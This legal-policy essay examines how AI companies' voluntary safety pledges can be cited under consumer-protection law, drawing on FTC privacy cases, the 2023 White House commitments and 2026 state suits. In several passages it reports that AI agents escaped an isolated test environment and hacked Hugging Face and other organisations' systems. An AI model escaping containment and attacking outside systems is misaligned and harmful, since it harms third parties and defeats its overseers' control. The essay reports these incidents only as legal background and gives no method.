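# Voluntary AI safety commitments and enforceable obligations: how companies' public promises become legally citable

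## Principles, pledges and obligations: what the law can cite

AI companies publish many safety documents that no law, or only a very recent one, requires: statements of principle, pledges signed at a government's invitation, plans for testing dangerous models and reports on those tests. A voluntary commitment is a public undertaking that a company makes without a law requiring it. Ordinarily nobody can ask a court to enforce one, because a promise to the public is not usually a contract and no statute requires the company to keep it. The company can still be sued over what it said in the commitment.

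California's case against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a recent example. In July 2026 the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. According to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. No court has yet tested the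 allegations. The deception charge depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was misleading, even if the company had no duty to promise anything.

### What companies publish

The loosest kind of document is the values statement. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quoted one from OpenAI's website, where chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". Although it uses the word "commitment", the statement is aspirational because it does not specify what the company will do, by when, or how anyone could check.

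In a joint pledge, several companies sign one text, usually with a government as host. A frontier safety framework is a single developer's published plan for testing its most capable models for severe risks and for the safeguards that follow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In all three, the developers committed to protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards proved insufficient.

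A system card is the report that a developer releases with a particular model, so it mostly describes tests already completed. Terms of service are the contract a customer accepts to use the product. A statutory filing is a document that a law requires. A framework that began as a voluntary document can now become a required one under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026.

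A document's title doesn't reliably show what kind of statements it contains, because frameworks include purely aspirational passages and a blog post can contain a plain assertion of fact.

### Three ways to cite a statement

A company's statement is legally citable if someone can use it in a legal proceeding as an obligation the company broke, as a false statement, or as evidence of something else.

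To use a company's public statement as the obligation itself, a claimant must show what the company committed to and that its conduct fell short. Something outside the statement must also make it binding. A contract may incorporate it, a statute may require the company to follow its own plan, or the company may have accepted a consent order, which is a binding settlement with a regulator that carries penalties for breach. Without one of these, breaking the commitment is not in itself a legal wrong.

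Citing a statement as false needs no such support, since the duty comes from general laws against misleading people. Consumer law defines deception as a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning important enough to affect their decisions. Investors have comparable protection. The timing also differs from that of a broken obligation, because the test is whether the statement was misleading when the company made it or while the company kept it public. Deleting a false statement does not cure the harm it has already done.

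The broadest use of a voluntary commitment is as evidence of some other fact. In a negligence case, where the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, a framework that describes a hazard in detail suggests that the company knew of it. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay Wildeford published in February 2025, argues that a precaution can become best practice across an industry if developers adopt it in response to a recognised risk and experts approve of it. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding what care was reasonable, so a company that omitted the precaution would then have a harder case to defend. The essay is about policy and cites no AI case in which this has happened. The argument is also stronger for precautions that companies carry out than for ones they have only pledged to take. A pledge that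 every signatory ignores is weak evidence of customary practice, though it may still show that they all recognised the danger.

Public statements are also useful to an outside plaintiff because they are available from the start. Until a court orders the company to hand over its records, the plaintiff has seen little of what went on inside. In the complaint that the Florida Attorney General filed against OpenAI in June 2026, the state claims personal knowledge of what OpenAI and the other defendants said in public, but makes the rest of its allegations only "upon information and belief". Plaintiffs use that phrase for claims they have grounds to believe but cannot yet confirm.

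That complaint also bases several kinds of legal claim on the same facts. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) reports ten claims under Florida's deceptive-practices statute and the law of negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. In response to suits over ChatGPT from at least eight states, OpenAI has said that it built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it.

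The routes differ in who may sue, what they must prove, and what they can get. An attorney general can usually sue for the public under a consumer statute without having suffered a loss, while a private claimant generally needs one. Fraud requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and that someone relied on it. Consumer statutes often require neither. Florida is asking for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of gains and an injunction. An injunction comes closest to enforcing a safety promise, because a judge can order a company to do what it promised.

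### Promise, fact, opinion and puffery

The legal effect of a company's statement depends largely on what kind of statement it is. A promise about future conduct is not false merely because the company later breaks it, since plans change. But a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a company that never had that intention misstated its intentions when it made the promise.

A statement of present or past fact is true or false when it is made, whatever the speaker's intentions. An opinion conveys what the speaker believes, so it can turn out wrong without having been a lie. It may still mislead if the speaker did not hold it, or if it implies a factual basis that did not exist. When Altman and Pachocki wrote "We believe the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", they were giving an ordinary opinion, and no record in OpenAI's files could show that such a future would not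 be safer.

Puffery is praise or optimism so general that courts hold no reasonable person would rely on it. When a plaintiff quotes a company's slogans, the company usually argues that they are puffery. Whether a word is puffery depends on context. "Robust" is probably puffery in an advertisement, but in a technical report, beside a description of a test, it may convey that the system passed.

Real statements mix these kinds. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was "strengthening" its safeguards and "investing significantly more" in its ability to step in when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both phrases describe current conduct. OpenAI's financial accounts could show whether spending rose, but "significantly" is a judgement, and the benefit to safety is partly a forecast.

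### One assurance in four wordings

Suppose that a developer wants to reassure people about how it tests its models.

If a company wrote "We care about safety," an investigator would have almost nothing to check, because a company can care about safety and still fail to achieve it. If internal messages showed managers treating safety with contempt, a plaintiff could argue that the statement was insincere. The company would answer that nobody chooses a product because of such a phrase.

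The statement "We aim to test before release" describes a purpose, which an investigator could check by looking for a testing budget, staff, and time set aside in the launch schedule. Releasing one untested model would be consistent with the aim, but releasing ten while employing no testers would suggest that the company never had it. The investigator would also have to decide what counts as a test, and whether a preview for selected customers counts as a release.

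Much more of the pledge **"We will not release a model rated High without safeguard X"** can be checked. "High" is a level on the developer's own risk scale. Records would show the model's rating, its release date and whether X was working by then. The rating is the weak point, because a developer could redefine "High", or release a model before it had finished rating it, and still say that it had kept to the letter of the pledge.

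A developer that says **"This test ran under constant monitoring"** is describing a past event, so it promises nothing about the next test and cannot plead that circumstances have changed. Logs, staff rotas and alert records would show whether anyone was watching and whether there were gaps. The remaining dispute would be whether "constant" monitoring includes monitoring by software whose output nobody was reading.

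California's allegations include something close to this last wording. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The article lists the legal grounds as public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the California statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state is paraphrasing OpenAI's assurance, and the original wording may matter a good deal. "We test under strict controls" could describe a general policy with lapses, while an assurance about particular sessions would be much harder to qualify afterwards. Whether any of the four sentences would decide a case depends on the legal route, the audience and the surrounding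 text.

### What the joint pledges provide about their own force

Three joint pledges recur in arguments about AI companies' promises. The oldest is the eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The commitments cover adversarial testing, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated media, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

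The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, uses the word "voluntary" throughout its preamble and states that the companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That clause deals with duration and provides no means of enforcement, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has its own power to act against deception. The clause also does not specify whether a state law could end the commitments or only a federal one.

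The scope is narrower than headlines suggested. In July, the commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, the benchmark became the signatory's own most advanced current model. If "current" means September 2023, nearly every flagship since then is covered. If it moves with each release, a company could launch a cheaper, slightly weaker model that the commitments don't cover.

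The commitments also vary in how strongly they are worded. The companies "commit to establishing" bounties for reported flaws, or to adding AI systems to their existing bounty programmes, and a reader can check whether they did. They will limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it. But they only "work toward" information sharing, and "commit generally" to privacy and the protection of children. Their public reports should include safety evaluations, except those of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose.

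Sixteen organisations, including Samsung, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. These are also "voluntary commitments", but one is firmer than anything in the 2023 text. In the copy held by the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below set thresholds.

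The companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assess whether the remaining risk stays below them. They also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they explain the changes publicly. But the text includes the principle that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and the one task with a deadline was for each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Many signatories did so. Wildeford, writing from Paris in February 2025, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 and an updated one from Google DeepMind.

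An earlier summit pledge had gone less well. Four developers agreed at Bletchley Park in 2023 to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They may have done so later.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the one-page accord, the companies agree to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent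 outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories named no common auditor and chose no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Anyone could check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a committee, but it would be harder to judge whether its controls are "robust".

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the Hindustan Times reported that it is not legally enforceable. Its closing lines still go further than those of the 2023 commitments, which the signatories intended to last until regulation replaced them. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), published by the conservative site The Western Journal, quotes the new lines, which say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law and that, regardless of whether anyone requires them, "each of our companies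 are committed to doing this". The present tense makes this closer to a statement about the company today than to a hope.

All three texts are public, but not every voluntary arrangement is. On 9 September 2026 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the voluntary framework for government review of frontier models that supports his executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes the process as confidential. Consumers can hardly claim that a document they have never seen misled them, so anything companies agreed to under such a framework would be of little use in a deception case, though a court might still obtain it as evidence.

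### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether the signatories of the 2023 commitments had kept them. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

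OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13.3%. The mean score was 53.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and the September group averaged 44.6%, even though both groups had more than 15 months to publish something.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results; the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. The second-weakest area was rewards for outside reports of flaws, with an average of 34.4% and eight companies at zero. This result is more surprising, because a bounty only attracts reports if people know about it. The highest average, 92.2% for labelling AI-generated media, overstates the companies' performance,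 because many of them made no audio or image models and met the indicators by default.

These scores measure public disclosure and cannot establish what the companies did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged them to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. A company could therefore score zero on a commitment it had fully met. The scoring can also be generous. Meta received a point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

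The two scorers agreed on only 75.6% of the pairs before discussion, even though they had the same wording and public record. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to uneven company documentation, but also to the ambiguity of the commitments themselves. A court asked to find a breach would face the same ambiguity, and the company's lawyers would argue for the reading under which it had complied.

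## Consumer protection law: the broken promise as deception

Consumer law gives a company less room to insist on its own reading of an ambiguous promise, because a claim means what reasonable consumers would take it to mean. The FTC (1983) explained this rule in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress that still provides its test for deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a claim conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

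The test takes the three elements of deception in turn: a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead, the reasonable consumer, and materiality.

### Representation, reasonable consumer, materiality

The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning. To find an implied claim, the FTC reads the whole document, considers which phrases appear next to each other and sometimes asks for outside evidence such as a consumer survey. The Listerine label, for instance, carried the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the agency found that this implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. An omission can also deceive if it makes a company's statements misleading, so a developer that advertised passing one safety test without disclosing that it had failed three others would risk a finding of deception.

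An objective advertising claim usually implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. Lacking that basis is enough to make the advertising deceptive. If a developer called its model "tested against misuse" but had no test results, the claim would be deceptive even if the model later turned out to be very hard to misuse.

Under the second element, companies are not liable for eccentric readings of their claims. The FTC gives the example of Danish pastry. A few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark, but using the name for pastry made elsewhere is not deceptive. A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and misleading a significant minority is enough. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It considers what doctors know when it reads a drug advertisement aimed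 at them, and how terminally ill people might respond when it reads an advertisement for a cure. It would likewise read a chatbot advertisement aimed at teenagers quite differently from a system card written for corporate security teams.

Puffery is also judged under this element. The agency generally leaves alone exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but it rejected the puffery defence for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle" because the phrase made other inflated claims around it more believable. Courts also apply puffery in suits by investors, who are a different audience. Fine print often fails to correct a false headline because many readers read only the headline.

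The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, reasoning that a business would not pay to promote something it thought its customers did not care about. It also presumes materiality when a claim significantly involves health or safety. In a case about Firestone tyres, it demanded "scrupulous accuracy" in safety advertising. Companies may rebut these presumptions, and some implied claims carry none. Without a presumption, the agency may need to prove materiality with a survey, credible testimony or proof that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature.

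### Why intent and contract do not matter

The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead and does not have to show that anyone was misled. Courts have long held that it does not have to prove intent to deceive either. Section 5 exists to protect the public from false impressions, which can come from honest mistakes as well as lies. Evidence of intent can still help the agency, which will infer that an implied claim was material if it can show that the seller meant to convey it.

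The duty comes from the statute, so it applies even if the consumer accepted no terms and paid nothing, and even if the promise lacked a formality that contract law requires. The FTC lists failure to perform promised services among the practices it has found deceptive.

That last item is hard to reconcile with the ordinary rule that a promise about the future is false only if the speaker never meant to keep it. In practice, the agency often avoids this problem by reading a published policy as a continuing description of how the company behaves. "We do not sell your data" is then true or false on each day it stays on the website. This reading suits a policy written in the present tense much better than a pledge to do something in three years.

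### How privacy policies became enforceable

In the late 1990s, no general US law required a website to have a privacy policy. But by January 2000, the law firm Wiggin and Dana (2000) was warning in *Beware* that companies with websites could still face liability. One of its two examples was GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages, had more than two million members, and was the subject of the FTC's first internet privacy case.

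GeoCities asked new members for their income, education, occupation and marital status, and labelled these questions optional. According to the FTC, the company told members it would not release these answers without their permission, then disclosed them to outside marketers. GeoCities settled in 1998 and agreed to post a clear notice of what it collected and why, to let members have their data deleted, and to get parents' consent before collecting information from children aged 12 or under. The terms the FTC announced included no fine.

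The case against the drug company Eli Lilly concerned much softer language. Lilly ran an email service that reminded subscribers to take their medication, including the antidepressant Prozac. In June 2001 an employee emailed all 669 subscribers announcing that the service was closing, and put every address in the "To:" line. The FTC's *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002) quotes privacy policies in which Lilly said that it "respects the privacy of visitors" and felt it important to maintain that privacy. The agency read such phrases as an implied factual claim that Lilly took steps appropriate in the circumstances to protect personal information. It alleged that this claim was false because Lilly had not trained the employee properly, tested the new program before use or had anyone experienced review it.

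The agency accepted that the disclosure was unintentional but still charged deception. It argued that Lilly had claimed a level of care it did not practise, and that the email revealed this. Lilly's policies also contained more concrete statements about security measures and encryption, so the case does not establish that "we respect your privacy" would have been enough alone. In the settlement, Lilly agreed to run a security programme with named staff, a risk assessment and a written annual review. As with GeoCities, the FTC announced no fine.

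These cases are weaker legal authority than their fame suggests, because the companies settled without admitting to breaking the law and no judge ruled on whether the agency had read their policies correctly. Some judicial support came later, in 2014, when a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss a deception claim based on the hotel group Wyndham's privacy policy. Wyndham settled the following year.

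### From a promise to a penalty

The companies that paid large sums in this field had already settled once. A case starts when the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Usually the company negotiates and signs a consent agreement, the public can comment for a set period (30 days for Lilly, 60 for GeoCities), and the commissioners vote on whether to make the order final. A final order has the force of law for that company, and in the Lilly and GeoCities cases each later violation could have carried a penalty of up to $11,000. By 2025 inflation adjustments had raised the maximum above $53,000.

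The FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first deception. Recovering consumers' money has also been harder since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency had mostly relied on does not allow it. A company that breaks a public promise for the first time may therefore have to do little more than promise the agency that it will not do so again. If it breaks that second promise, it can face large penalties.

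Google went through both steps within two years. In October 2011 it settled FTC charges that it had used deceptive tactics and broken its privacy promises when it launched its social network Buzz. The order barred Google from misrepresenting how much control people had over the collection of their information. Google then told users of Apple's Safari browser that Safari's default settings would block a certain advertising cookie, a small file that tracks people between websites. The FTC alleged that Google placed the cookie on their computers anyway for several months in 2011 and 2012, in many cases by circumventing those settings. In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order. It denied liability, which led one commissioner to dissent, and a federal court later approved the settlement over the objections of the advocacy group Consumer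 Watchdog.

The complaint against Google also cited an industry code. Google had said that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members must disclose how they collect and use data. As an analysis on JD Supra explains, this charge relied on the 2011 order, in which Google had agreed not to misrepresent how far it complied with any private privacy programme. An AI developer that claims to follow the Seoul commitments is making a similar statement about a text that others helped to write. If the claim is false, the FTC could treat it as an ordinary deception, but penalties would follow only if the developer were already under an order with such a clause. (European consumer law has an express rule for codes of conduct, which depends on whether the commitment is firm and can be verified.)

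The FTC's 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook kept letting outside apps collect data about their users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. In April 2014 Facebook publicly promised to stop developers from collecting friends' data, but it told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year, and it allegedly kept sharing data with some until at least June 2018.

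Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and the commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The new order runs for 20 years. It creates an independent privacy committee of the board, so that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, no longer has sole control of privacy decisions. It also requires an outside assessor to test the privacy programme without relying mainly on what managers say. Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter and faces civil and criminal penalties if a certification is false. Several of these controls resemble those AI companies now offer voluntarily, such as outside evaluators and board committees, but they are compulsory for Facebook because it signed an order.

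### Changing a promise after people have relied on it

Gateway Learning, the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, promised in its privacy policy that it would not sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with their children's age ranges and sex. Two months later it replaced the promise with a statement that it might share such details with "reputable companies", and kept renting out data it had collected under the old wording.

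The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) contains three charges. The first is that Gateway made its original promise false by renting out the data. The second is that applying the new policy to old data was an unfair practice, which under Section 5 means one that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The third is that Gateway posted the revised policy without pointing out any material changes, although it had promised to notify people of them. The FTC did not allege that Gateway intended to break its original promise when it made it.

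In the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to share the older data unless customers opted in. The FTC described the case as its first about a material change to a privacy policy. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, summed up the principle: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

The principle fits some AI promises better than others. If a chatbot company promised not to train its models on users' conversations and then began training on conversations it had already collected, the case would closely resemble Gateway's. A safety framework mostly concerns models that the developer has not yet released, so withdrawing a promise before the next release does not affect anything earlier customers had already handed over. A business that had signed a three-year subscription because of the framework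 would have a stronger complaint, though it would need to show that it could not reasonably have avoided the loss by leaving. The notice charge is easier to apply to safety frameworks. A developer that has said it will explain changes to its framework, and then edits the text without saying so, has made a false statement about how it handles changes, even if the edit is sensible.

### Would the test reach an AI pledge?

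In July 2023, shortly after the first seven companies signed the White House commitments, the law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC could enforce them. Senior officials from each company had affirmed the commitments in public, and several companies had repeated or expanded them on their websites. The FTC had brought many cases against businesses that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes, including the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield schemes for transferring European data to the United States. The firm considered at least some of the AI commitments specific enough to act on immediately, such as those on testing and on reporting a model's capabilities and limits.

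Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* reached the same conclusion more cautiously, saying that a company that ignored its commitments "could" be exposed under Section 5. Both pieces are lawyers' forecasts, made without an AI case to rely on.

Kelley Drye admitted that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies wiggle room, but argued that the FTC looks at the net impression on an ordinary consumer rather than parsing the wording as a contracts lawyer would. *Eli Lilly* partly supports this, since the agency treated a polite phrase as a claim about appropriate care. Whether it could do the same with an AI pledge would depend on the surrounding text. A developer that writes "we take safety seriously" above a description of round-the-clock monitoring has probably implied that the monitoring is adequate.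 A promise to "work toward" sharing information implies that the company is making some effort, and a single meeting with its competitors might make that true.

Whether a claim is deceptive under Section 5 depends on how consumers would understand it, but consumers were not the audience for the White House and Seoul commitments. A pledge that exists only in a government document may never have influenced a purchase. This problem largely disappears once a developer puts the pledge on a product page or sends it to a hospital that is deciding whether to buy. An investigator would therefore want the sales material at least as much as the signed pledge.

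Materiality is harder to predict. The presumption that safety claims are material grew out of products such as tyres, where the buyer is the person who gets hurt. The frontier commitments are largely about dangers to everyone, such as help with biological weapons, and a customer who wants a chatbot for spreadsheets might choose the same one whether or not its developer had tested for those dangers. However, the FTC also presumes that express claims are material whatever their subject, and it counts consumers' preferences whatever the reasons behind them, so people who prefer a careful developer on purely moral grounds count as much as people who fear for themselves. Business customers may have a more practical concern, such as whether an agent will break out of a test environment and into their systems. But the developer could rebut the presumption of materiality with sales data or a survey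 showing that the claim had no effect on what anyone bought.

Private individuals cannot sue under Section 5. Only the FTC can enforce it, so even a strong case depends on the agency's willingness to act. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration, and to seek to modify or set aside orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC later set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. In the client podcast *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta treats that decision as a leading example of a retreat from theories that might slow innovation, but adds that the agency continues to pursue companies over allegedly deceptive claims about what their AI products can do. The FTC could therefore pursue a false safety claim as deceptive, or decline to because it might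 slow innovation.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal and investigation

On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a broad theory of deception for AI, aimed at a different kind of broken promise. In a draft policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy", it said that a developer may deceive users if it secretly steers a model's answers towards goals they did not ask for and would not expect. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, contrasts this with earlier AI cases, which mostly concerned exaggerated capabilities, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "robot lawyer".

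Under the FTC's theory, AI companies implicitly promise that their models aim for accuracy, and users expect this unless told otherwise. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) reports that the agency quotes the companies' marketing as proof, because they have for years presented their systems as tools that give the best answer they can. The agency also cites one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without further checking, as the law firm Steptoe reports. Ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", do not breach the implied promise, because they come from the limits of the technology. A developer does breach it by deliberately steering a model's answers, and the agency gives the example of training a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer regards as historical injustices.

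Under the proposal, a developer can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further its aims depart from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. This matters for safety commitments because a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is also pursuing a goal its user did not request. Most users would probably expect that refusal, and a well-publicised safety policy would make the expectation easier to prove. Deliberately giving a weaker answer without saying so would be harder to defend. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns of uncertainty for companies that must reconcile the theory with state law and their own responsible-AI commitments, and notes that industry is likely to argue that terms such as "accuracy" and "objectivity" are undefined.

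The proposal originated in an executive order of December 2025, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by algorithms and which Colorado replaced in May 2026. The FTC argued that compliance with a state law is no defence to deception, and that Section 5 may override a state law that forces a company to deceive. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Kevin Moriarty (2026) called the deception theory "fairly aggressive" and found no meaningful argument that it frees companies from state AI laws. A company could usually comply with both Section 5 and the state law by telling users how it had changed the model's outputs.

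Civil liberties groups objected to the FTC's AI policy proposal as a whole. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argued that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and urged the FTC to return to protecting consumers. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

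Comments closed on 31 July. In mid-September, Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* described a final policy as still to come, and late that month DiResta also called the statement proposed. Even a final version would create no new legal duty, because a policy statement only explains how an agency intends to apply existing law.

The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke on 25 September about the incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. He objected to describing agents as if they had wills of their own, and suggested that responsibility lies with the developers who instruct them. He also said that the US should use its existing legal tools, and that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

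Five days later, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which would mean that attack did not prompt it. An investigation allows the agency to demand internal documents that could show whether the labs' public assurances matched their practice, but it is not a charge.

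### State law and California's three prongs

Every state has its own statute against unfair or deceptive practices, and Kelley Drye describes the states' authority as virtually identical to the FTC's. But the differences may matter more for a company that breaks a safety promise. State attorneys general can often obtain civil penalties for a first violation, without an earlier order, and many of the statutes also let private parties sue. California and Florida relied on statutes of this kind when they sued OpenAI in 2026.

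California's UCL has three prongs, and a claimant needs to satisfy only one. Under the "unlawful" prong, a business practice that breaks almost any other law also breaks the UCL, so the UCL can provide a remedy when the other law's is weak. The "unfair" prong covers practices that no specific law forbids. In consumer cases, some courts weigh the harm to consumers against the reasons for the practice, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has already adopted. The "fraudulent" prong is the closest to Section 5. It requires only that members of the public are likely to be deceived, not proof of traditional fraud.

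The attorney general, district attorneys and certain city and county lawyers may sue on the public's behalf. They can ask for an injunction, restitution and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if each misled customer counts as a separate violation. Private claimants can ask for an injunction and restitution but not damages. Since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, private claimants must also have lost money or property because of the practice.

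People who paid can meet that condition more easily than it might seem. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that a buyer who would not have bought a lock had it not been wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money, even if the lock worked perfectly. By the same reasoning, a subscriber who chose a chatbot because of a false statement about safety testing might be able to sue. A user of the free version probably could not, nor could a member of the public whose only complaint was that the developer had put everyone at risk.

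### Is a company's account of itself commercial speech?

Before 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public, and Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, used that right to sue Nike. In the 1990s, critics had accused the company of tolerating abuse and illegally low pay in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. It said, among other things, that the workers received at least the legal wage and that it protected them from physical and sexual abuse. Kasky alleged that these statements were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects even mistaken speakers, and the lower courts agreed.

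The California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in 2002 by four votes to three. It looked at who was speaking, to whom and about what. Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations to actual and potential customers in order to sell its products. Its statements were therefore commercial speech, which the Constitution does not protect if it is false or misleading. The letters to universities counted as commercial speech because universities buy a great deal of sports equipment. Nike remained free to argue about policy, such as how far American companies should answer for conditions in foreign factories.

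The dissenting judges thought the result lopsided, because Nike could be held liable for mistakes that its critics could make without liability. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike settled soon afterwards, before any court had ruled on whether its statements were true, and paid $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

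*Kasky* would probably cover much of what AI developers publish. A company that writes that it runs its tests under constant oversight is stating a fact about its own operations to readers who include customers. An executive's essay on why the world should slow down AI development is closer to the policy argument that the court left protected. A safety framework contains both factual claims and policy argument, and its developer could argue that it wrote the document for governments and researchers. A plaintiff could reply that governments and researchers also buy AI models, just as the universities in *Kasky* bought Nike's products. However, other states and the federal courts do not have to follow California, and the narrow vote suggests that they might not.

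### Can an aspiration mislead?

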